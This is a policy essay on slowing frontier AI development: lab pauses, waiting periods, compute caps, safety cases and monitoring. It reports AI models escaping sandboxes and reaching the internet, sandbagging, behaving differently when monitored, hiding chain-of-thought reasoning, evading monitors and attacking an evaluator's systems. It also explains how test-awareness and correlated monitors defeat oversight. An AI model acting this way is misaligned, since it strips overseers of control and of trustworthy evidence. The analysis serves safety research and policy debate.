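OpenAI's new defences failed within weeks. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work and the model ran for another two and a half hours, five times the 30 minutes staff were supposed to have.

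OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. On 23 October, about four weeks after Forkast's report, it said training had resumed with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that it moved training and testing into offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. Those models escaped from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to confine a program, and found new routes to the internet. They also passed messages between tasks that should have been isolated. The exercise was a much tougher test than any OpenAI described in August, and it led OpenAI to disclose a flaw in software that many other organisations use.

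An outside review found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. The company has since extended that monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It has also released Astra models to the public.

### Anthropic's delay, waiting period and release hold

Anthropic announced three steps of its own on 30 November. The largest is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". No incident prompted the delay. Lotz reports that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic will postpone pretraining again if necessary.

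Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, which could set it back more than the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI may develop, want a much longer slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's plans a step in the right direction but not enough, and argues that making the risk very small would take many years.

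The second step is an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Researchers can still use the previous model, so Anthropic loses only the new model's advantage over it. Like the waiting period proposed in California's SB 27, this one limits internal use, but Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and could end the experiment at any time.

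Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures can catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei wants better filters against misuse before releasing them. The pause costs Anthropic sales and protects the public from criminals who would use a new model, but it does little about accidents during training or internal use, since Anthropic can keep working with models it does not sell.

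| Step | Trigger | Length | Known cost | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Attack on Hugging Face; signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks for models intended for release, longer for some other work | Research delays; monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what it covers | A White House official said OpenAI had reported plans to delay Astra's release |
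| OpenAI's September pause | A model in training reached the internet | About four weeks | Lost training time | OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Decision to require better security and alignment | At least six weeks | A large part of any lead over rivals | Anthropic's own account |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Each model that advances the frontier | 14 days | Slower use of the best model in research | Anthropic's own account |
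| Anthropic's release hold | Safeguards behind capabilities | No fixed end | Sales of new models | Anthropic's own account |

The White House official's statement, reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), confirms that OpenAI told the government about a delay, but not that particular training runs stopped. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle check its delay from inside the company.

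None of Anthropic's three steps fits the situations in which its policy firmly requires a delay. The company removed its promise to pause in February and then voluntarily delayed training in November, so the written policy was a poor guide to its conduct. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but writes that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". That promise is broader than any in the policy, and it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe.

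Anthropic may find its promise to stop harder to keep now that it has public shareholders. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the company's stock-market debut. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes the company as worth $1 trillion and losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Investors may tolerate a delay of six weeks, but a year would test them far more.

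### Doubts inside the companies

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

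OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. That is the main weakness of Anthropic's own release hold, and it may help explain why the company also delayed pretraining.

The report does not establish how common these doubts are, and employees can be wrong about the risks. But employees have seen models and test results that outsiders have not. If many of them think their company's strongest models are unsafe to release, the companies' policies have not ensured, as intended, that safeguards were ready before the capabilities arrived.

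### How far can the public rely on voluntary restraint?

AI companies do sometimes accept delays for safety. OpenAI held up its own training twice in about three months, at real cost, though no law required it to. Anthropic acted even though no accident had forced it to. Executives who say that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible should have to explain these cases.

All of the completed pauses were short, though, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. OpenAI's experience in September shows the risk of that arrangement. It had recently strengthened its defences and was confident enough to restart some training, but the defences failed because of a configuration error and a broken shutdown system. OpenAI may have been sincere and still misjudged its readiness.

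The public record is also biased because companies choose which pauses to announce. Outsiders cannot count how often a test gave a worrying result and work continued, or how often staff asked for a delay and managers refused. Suppose a company has ten serious warnings in a year, ignores eight, pauses after the other two, and announces both pauses. It would look more cautious than a company that had one warning and ignored it.

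No company has yet held back for long while a rival pulled clearly ahead, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its old promise. Anthropic's delay could become more informative in January if the company explains what standard it set and lets outsiders check whether it has met it. Others could then judge the decision to resume. If Anthropic simply starts training, they will know that it waited six weeks but not whether the wait achieved its purpose.

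## Where should the stopping points lie?

A rule for every lab, unlike Anthropic's voluntary waiting period, would need a limit that outsiders could check. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts the possible limits into three types. Input limits reduce the resources, mainly computing power, that companies put into making AI more capable. Safety gates require a company to meet a safety standard before it continues. Speed limits restrict how much progress companies can make in a given time.

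Leicht expects American politicians to try to slow AI down soon, perhaps after more harmful incidents. If nobody has worked out a good method by then, he thinks they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a lab or two, or summoning the chief executives and telling them that recursive self-improvement is banned.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

A capability threshold, like those in the labs' own safety policies, is a level of ability that triggers extra duties or a halt. Hacking is fairly easy to test because an evaluator can tell a model to break into a protected computer and see whether it succeeds. Automation of AI research is harder to test because it depends on how a whole company divides its work between people and models.

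One possible measure is the number of experiments each researcher runs. OpenAI has tracked this since January 2025, and Fortune (2026) reports that it reached its highest level in mid-August 2026. Several OpenAI teams had also stopped holding office hours for technical problems, because AI agents now handled much of that work. But a researcher with plenty of agents can run many uninformative experiments, so the number of experiments could rise without faster progress. OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

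The AI Futures Project uses milestones instead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as AI so useful that companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give it up. The definition is easy to understand, but no company will ever face that choice, so an evaluator would have to guess what a company would choose.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, wants thresholds for particular kinds of automated research that are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to other work, such as new applications, safety research or defences against misuse. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. This is milder than a halt and might be easier to agree on in advance, since people who doubt that the threshold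 will ever be reached would expect the rule never to apply.

Whether a lab has already reached a stopping point could depend on what is measured. IFP reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person, has been doubling about every seven months. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. But as of August 2026, tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in overall AI capabilities. A lab might therefore have already reached a threshold based on performance on research tasks but not one based on the general pace of progress.

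A stopping point set at full automation would probably come too late. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a research project almost instantly, and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. The project finishes ten times as fast. If AI does 99% of the work, it finishes 100 times as fast. Real projects would speed up less, because experiments take time to run and need chips, but most of the speedup could still happen before AI took over the last human task.

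If a company had to stop when its model crossed a threshold, it might train the model to do badly on the tests. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could usually detect this by training the model a little more on AI research tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's research records for signs of cheating. They would also keep some tests private so companies could not prepare for them. Auditors would need access to models that the public never sees to do all of this.

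Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model's training or internal use, as well as its release, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He would require a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but expects disputed judgments under any process, because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

Leicht doubts that many politicians will be reassured by a plan to allow a little recursive self-improvement and then slow down at just the right time. Oversight also has to keep up with the models, but passing a bill can take longer than developing a new generation of AI, and a lot could go wrong between quarterly reports.

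### Waiting periods

Amodei thinks no company should let a model build its successor without human involvement or understanding, but no obvious line separates that from the help with research that AI already gives. He would therefore restrict when a company may use a new model for capabilities research of any kind. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Even 60 days would be more than four times as long as Anthropic's own experiment.

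To enforce the wait, an auditor would need to know when the company finished training the model and what its staff then used it for. The finish date is easy to establish if training has a clear end, but companies often keep improving a model after they start using it. To find out how staff used the model, the auditor would have to read records of its activity and decide which tasks counted as AI research. Lifland and colleagues think that is feasible with some practice.

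The word "significantly" creates a loophole in the rule. A company could improve its model by 4% five times, claim that no single step was significant, and end up with a model almost 22% better. An agency could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait. A company might also label capabilities research as safety work, or let a business partner do the research with the new model and share the results.

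Exceptions are difficult for the same reason. If a company could not use its best model to look for security flaws or test new safeguards, the wait would slow some of the work it was meant to make time for. But if the law exempted all safety research, companies would have a reason to define it broadly. Lifland and colleagues would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop these if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

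One proposal is a much longer wait, perhaps nine months, before a developer may use a new model for research. Customers would usually have the model before then, which would give the public an early view of what was coming. The wait would also delay the point at which a misaligned model was capable enough to sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals.

A fixed waiting period does little harm when models improve slowly, because the previous model is nearly as good as the new one. The harm grows as AI speeds up research. People who think rapid recursive self-improvement is impossible should therefore expect the rule to do little harm, which may make it easier to pass than a cap on computing. Leicht argues more generally that enforcing a speed limit would be a practical way to ban the most extreme form of recursive self-improvement without first proving that it can happen.

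### Caps on research computing

AI companies divide their chips between serving customers and developing better models. A cap would limit the share that goes to development. Inspectors can measure computing power. The United Nations (2025) notes in its work on verifying frontier AI that only a few companies have enough of it to matter.

Measuring the total is easier than finding out what each chip is doing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose three steps:

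1. The company logs every job on its chips, including how long it ran, what kind of chip it used and whether the results feed into training.
2. Staff and AI tools classify each job according to whether it helps to make models more capable. They convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and estimate how much capacity was idle.
3. The company publishes the share of computing that went to each purpose, and an independent auditor verifies the figures.

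In one illustration, a company initially uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, including safety. After moving resources, it uses 19% for capabilities research, 51% for customers and 11% for other research. The company still uses its chips and earns money from them, so the cap need not leave expensive data centres idle.

The weakest step is deciding what counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. That covers training, experiments, preparing data and running AI agents that help with any of these. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely and that many cases are borderline. For example, a method for making models follow instructions more reliably could improve both safety and sales.

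In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed a way to avoid judging each safety project. A company would use at least 70% of its computing to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and would have to publish the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions. If it used the safety share for capabilities research, it would pay the whole cost and give its competitors the results. However, researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's most advanced systems, because publication would reveal how those systems work. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules were working.

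A company could also hide chips from the auditor or report false figures for some of them. Anyone checking would have to compare the logs with purchases, electricity use and the number of chips in each building.

Another problem with capping the share of chips used for research is that the number allowed grows whenever a company buys more chips. If a company with a million chips had to cut its research share from 64% to 15%, its research chips would fall from 640,000 to 150,000. Once it had about 4.3 million chips, it could use 640,000 for research again without breaking the rule. If its chip count doubled every year, that would take a little over two years, and the newer chips would probably be faster.

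*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* avoids this with a fixed ceiling on the total computing power a company may use for research. Below the ceiling, companies would pay a progressive tax, making each additional unit of research more expensive. The ceiling would address dangers that might appear suddenly, such as a misaligned model, and the tax would address those that grow gradually. A separate limit on individual training runs would make evasion harder. Like the compute thresholds in existing laws, the ceiling would need regular revision as algorithms improved.

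Caps have some unexpected political support. Leicht says they are popular because they seem easy to measure and agree to. Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing from research to running its products. Sacks, who is sceptical about recursive self-improvement, would like companies to spend less on it and more on making good products. People can hold either position without accepting that AI might cause a catastrophe. Leicht notes the cynical explanation that Meta is interested because it is better at distributing mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. He also thinks input limits look fairly easy to game.

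### OpenAI's limits relative to people

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents keeping people in control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and companies should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

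*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", as one measure of progress.

Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. It is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the average loss per token, where a token is a word or part of a word:

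perplexity = *e*^(total loss ÷ number of tokens)

Suppose a model reads three tokens to which it had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses (the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities) are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is about 1.39, and raising *e* to that average gives a perplexity of 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed perplexity.

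A company can calculate perplexity during pretraining, so it could stop a run that was about to cross the limit, whereas tests of a completed model come too late for that. But companies would have to use the same text and divide the loss by the same unit. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 80 on one passage, but the first divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 80. Their perplexities are about 2.2 and 2.7, although they predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem.

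Reinforcement learning is harder to deal with. A company could stop pretraining just above the minimum loss and then make the model far more useful by training it on tasks, much as GPT-5.2 far outperformed GPT-4 despite a similar loss.

Perplexity also seems ill-suited to measuring intelligence "relative to people". Even fairly weak language models predict text better than people do, so human performance on the same test would be a useless limit. Regulators would have to find out by other means which perplexity corresponded to which abilities, and recheck this for each new training method.

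OpenAI did not give a number for the limit. Constantin adds that OpenAI's post did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The number would matter a great deal. If OpenAI's losses are in natural logarithms, a limit 10% below its current perplexity would be about eight months away at the pace its models have improved since February, compared with almost five years at their pace before 2026.

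Downes reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI has accepted that companies should have to demonstrate safeguards before they go further, and its critics can hold it to that. But a limit that rises with human abilities could become very weak. If those abilities include what people can do with AI, each new model would raise the limit for the next one.

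The proposal may still suit the industry's political interests. Leicht argues that pacing could protect AI companies from a crackdown close to nationalisation if progress frightened politicians. A limit with no number offers little such protection, because frightened politicians would still have to choose the number.

### How much time would each measure buy?

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much delay several of these measures would cause, using a model of how computing power, human researchers and AI assistance combine to produce better AI.

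| Measure | Main assumptions | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 15% on capabilities research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
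| Six-week delay in pretraining | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The figures for the waits and the pretraining delay are medians, and Lifland stresses that the forecasts for the longer wait vary widely. He also calls it generous to assume the wait would cover every small improvement, so a law covering only "significantly" better models would probably achieve less. Larsen and Dean call their estimate for the cap rough and are not very confident in any particular detail of their proposal.

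Nobody outside the project can test these predictions yet, and the project favours caps on computing, which perform best in its own estimates. The ranking is still plausible. Going from 64% to 15% would remove more than three-quarters of a company's computing for capabilities research, while a 14-day wait would leave all of it in use. The cut would slow progress by less than three-quarters, because researchers would give up their least useful experiments first.

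The estimate for the pretraining delay is the most surprising. Delaying pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only about 5% to 7% of that time, because the work before and after pretraining can continue. Meanwhile, researchers can test better designs and prepare better data, so the model they start training in January should be better than the one they would have started in November. They can also use the free chips for other experiments or for reinforcement learning on existing models, which can still help with the research.

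Lifland thinks the calculation slightly understates the delay. Six weeks of work on alignment and security could also be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. But delaying one run slows AI down much less than it might seem. A similar rule for all companies would also need to restrict the research around the run.

### Brake now, or wait for signs of danger?

Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap computing power for research now. They disagree partly about which limit is easier to enforce, but mainly about whether to slow down before anyone has detected a specific danger.

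Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares an approach like Amodei's to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may take longer to work than expected. Westover also doubts that companies and auditors could judge the distance, since nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for a model capable enough to be dangerous.

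The faster AI improves, the lower a stopping threshold needs to be. Suppose a developer stops three months after a model reaches the threshold, because evaluators need time to test the model and officials need time to decide. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, the newest model will by then handle tasks about 35% longer than those at the threshold. If AI-assisted research shortens the doubling time to one month, it will handle tasks eight times as long. A threshold that leaves enough room today could therefore be far too high in a year.

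There is a good argument for waiting before stopping, and some of it comes from the AI Futures Project itself. Lifland and colleagues point out that a constant cap on research computing adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Extra time should be more useful later, when the risks are higher and more capable models can help with safety research. Leicht thinks halting AI progress and then having to resume in a worse position would be a blunder. IFP adds that slower progress could delay cures for diseases and other benefits.

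Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks people worry far too much about the harm from regulating AI too much. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that this harm is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She also thinks a halt would be unlikely to last extremely long, because people would not forget a technology with such large benefits. Her first argument is strong if the chance of catastrophe is substantial, but it is less helpful in choosing between a 14-day wait and a complete halt, because it always favours the stricter measure.

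In August, the AI Futures Project's team disagreed about whether to slow AI aggressively straight away. Some members thought it would clearly be good, while others thought it would make no difference or help only slightly. They all wanted to try out moderate measures immediately, so that governments and companies would know how to use stronger ones.

That seems right, and it suggests different starting points for different measures. IFP recommends early policies that do little harm or bring clear benefits even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous. Audited records of computing use meet this standard, since almost any later rule would need them. A waiting period comes close, because it does little harm if new models do not speed up research much. A 15% cap does not meet the standard, because companies would lose most of their capabilities research whether or not the danger was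 real.

A cap that severe should therefore have a trigger that comes well before AI research is fully automated. A reasonable trigger would be a measured doubling in the pace of progress, probably caused by AI. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met a similar threshold of its own, so legislators who chose this trigger might have to apply the cap to at least one company immediately.

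## What evidence would justify going on?

A conditional pause needs conditions for ending it as well as for starting it. People who want AI companies to stop "until it is safe" may be asking for a proof of safety, a risk below an agreed level, agreement among scientists, or safeguards good enough for the next step. A company might put such safeguards in place within months, but it might never be able to prove that its system is safe.

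### Four meanings of "until it is safe"

Engineers can prove that some small programs always meet their specifications. To prove the same of a frontier model, they would need a precise description of acceptable behaviour and a theory of generalisation, or how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that no satisfactory theory exists and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. A government that required proof before letting companies go on might therefore block the AI that researchers need to produce that proof.

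A limit on risk is less demanding. Amodei writes that people can never reduce risks "to precisely zero" but can make them very small with the right choices. In *We're not ready*, a 2023 forum post, Holden Karnofsky thought it would probably be good to ban models beyond the state of the art until there was a "convincing and science-backed way of bounding the risks". Bounding a risk means showing that it is no higher than some figure, which is easier than measuring it exactly but still requires someone to choose the figure.

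The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a scientific consensus, which would help people who cannot judge the evidence themselves, but the scientists need some other standard to decide whether they agree. A stubborn minority could also prevent a consensus for years, and many of the best-informed experts work for companies that want to continue.

The last standard covers only the next step. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, held itself to such a standard in 2026, after AI agents in one of its hacking tests took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests and promised three changes before resuming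 them: tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designed the tests. In October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made the changes and could resume most of its testing.

AISI named its conditions in advance, so outsiders could compare them with what it later did. But an organisation can meet a condition such as "install monitoring" with monitoring that misses things. Small risks also add up. If each new model carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance over 20 models would be about 18%, even though each step might have looked acceptable at the time.

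### A safety case, step by step

To argue that a risk is low enough, a company can write a safety case. Anthropic published something close to one in October 2025, about the danger that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. It contains the four main parts of a safety case:

1. **The claim.** Anthropic put the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe at very low, but not completely negligible. The claim did not cover criminals using the model.
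2. **The argument.** The model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, and it probably lacked the ability to carry out complicated sabotage without getting caught.
3. **The evidence.** Anthropic relied on tests of the model's behaviour and abilities, and on what staff had seen while using it.
4. **The independent challenge.** A separate team inside Anthropic reviewed the report, and so did METR. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with all of the reasoning.

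The two parts of the argument support each other, since serious sabotage would take both bad goals and the ability to act on them. But the part about ability gets weaker with every generation of models. Once a model can hide sabotage, the company has to show that the model has no such goals, or that the company's own controls would work anyway, and both are much harder to test than ability.

OpenAI now wants a document of this kind before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives early guidelines on technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each level of capability brings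 new complexity.

### How much risk do other industries accept?

Aviation regulators in the US and Europe expect each type of failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, that is one failure of each type every 20 years on average. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of reactor operation, or about one a century across 100 reactors. Its benchmark for a large, early release of radiation is ten times stricter.

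There is no agreed figure for the acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe in deaths and dollars but does not set an acceptable probability. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November leaves open how a company would pass each threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Stuart Russell has suggested that the risk of human extinction should be no more than about one in 100 million a year. If the lower median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5%, were spread evenly over 50 years, it would be 0.1% a year, or 100,000 times Russell's figure. The survey recorded opinions, not measurements, but a gap that large is hard to explain by measurement error.

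Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei compares frontier models with cars, airplanes and drugs. Those products have to meet quite different standards. A drug regulator may accept a serious known side effect if the medicine does patients more good than harm, and a patient can refuse to take it. Nobody can opt out of the risk from a runaway AI system, so nuclear reactors are a closer comparison.

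Even that comparison is imperfect, mainly because of how engineers get their numbers. An aircraft maker measures how often individual parts fail and combines the results, rather than flying a new plane for billions of hours. If two separate systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. That calculation works only if the failures are independent, and engineers work hard to keep them independent.

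OpenAI layers its defences so that an accident can happen only if all of them fail, an approach borrowed from aerospace and nuclear power. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of bad actions. If their mistakes are independent, only one bad action in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same trick fools every monitor, one in ten gets through. Monitors built from similar models may well have the same blind spots, and an AI agent, unlike a crack in an aircraft wing, can search for weaknesses in its monitors.

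It also isn't obvious whether a risk limit for AI should apply to each task, each model or each year. Aviation and nuclear power can use flight hours and reactor-years, which are repeated many times under similar conditions, with decades of accident reports to learn from. But one AI model may run as thousands of copies, so a single flaw could appear in all of them at once.

### What a clean test record can show

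Suppose evaluators run *n* independent trials of a model and see no failures. If the true chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of a completely clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident, they rule out any value of *p* that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

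| Clean trials | Failure rate they can rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 3 million | Above one in a million |

Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, a model that performs a million tasks a day could fail 1,000 times a day. A large AI company could afford three million trials. At $10 each, they would cost $30 million, about twice the earlier estimate for a single training run of 10^25 operations. The number of trials is therefore a smaller problem for AI than for aircraft.

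The bigger problem is that the trials may not resemble real use. Three thousand versions of the same coding task are not 3,000 independent trials. Evaluators also cannot directly test whether a model would take over a country, so they have to test smaller substitutes, such as whether it tries to escape a sealed network.

The calculation fails if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never in a test that it recognises, and it recognises 99% of tests. In 3,000 trials, it would mistake only about 30 for real tasks, and the chance that it behaves well in all 30 is about 74%. The evaluators would therefore probably report a failure rate below 0.1% when the true rate was 1%. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would reveal the problem.

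This possibility has become harder to dismiss. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises a December 2025 AISI report, which found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. A year later, AISI found that models sometimes act differently when they are monitored, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

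Models also cheat on tests. In one hacking test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt did no damage and set off a security alert. AISI treats its counts of such cases as minimums because its monitor may have missed some.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic and by checking a model's internal activity for signs that it has detected a test. They can also count failures in ordinary use, which provides far more trials, but those failures affect real people.

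### How well does monitoring work?

Tests before use cannot settle the question, so companies also monitor their models during use. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Many monitoring techniques are new, and nobody understands their limits well.

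The most useful evidence has been the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. Pachocki says OpenAI relies on it because, during training, the company rewards the results of the reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) called monitoring this text promising but imperfect, and warned that the method might be fragile.

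In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over what appeared in their reasoning, which was encouraging because it should make deception easier to catch. By November, the company's researchers were less hopeful. They found that better pretraining lets models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the reasoning. The measures of both effects were imperfect, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

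AISI reached a similar conclusion in December from its own tests of models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning and are better at leaving things out of their visible reasoning when told to. In simulated escapes, newer models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

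These results have limits. The models were following instructions to hide their reasoning or to escape, and AISI has no figures on how often they would do so in ordinary use. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also states that "alignment is not solved".

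Pachocki had written much the same in September. He believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He did not say that current models were likely to cause a catastrophe or that all training should stop. His view deserves weight because he has seen OpenAI's unreleased models and is admitting a weakness in his own company's work, although OpenAI would also benefit from rules that slowed its competitors.

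Some evidence does support going on. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to one boundary by not trying to trick people into helping them, so some of their training had carried over to an unplanned situation. METR's low estimate of the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models is also encouraging. Optimists add that developers can survive many failures and learn from each one, as engineers learned from collapsed bridges.

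That has been true so far because the failures have been small. But the decision to go on concerns the next model, and this model's good behaviour is only indirect evidence of how the next one will behave. Pachocki warns that alignment may improve, but not fast enough to keep up with intelligence. He hopes to strengthen monitoring by giving monitors access to a model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning, but he expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how far people can trust the monitoring.

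### Should a safety case decide when to slow down?

Westover thinks that, at least for now, convincing outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control should not be enough to let a company go on. He is criticising a scheme that requires a company to halt development if the auditors find its argument unconvincing. He argues that companies would stop too late under this scheme, and that it would fail even if auditors could perfectly predict the direct harm from using a model, because someone could still steal the model, or the methods behind it, from a company with poor security.

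He also thinks that a promise to stop later does little for cooperation. Rivals struggle to believe it, and a sudden halt might leave governments too little time to negotiate. A company that slows down now visibly gives something up, which is better evidence that it means what it says. The scheme could even make companies less open by giving them a reason to release fewer models and avoid tests in which a model might do something alarming.

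His most serious objection is that, without a mature science of risk assessment, auditors assessing these arguments would have to rely on disputed judgments while companies pressed them to approve. They might treat one company more leniently than another. He fears that companies would probably carry on as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". He adds that a safety case could also hold up useful AI for too long.

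Westover would start with simpler limits, such as forbidding the use of any model less than six months old in AI research, or cutting research computing to 10% of its end-of-2026 level, or to zero. Meanwhile, researchers would develop a science of risk assessment, and governments would seek an international ban until someone knew how to build powerful AI safely. So his plan also depends on a judgment about safety, but people would make it later, when he hopes they will be better at it.

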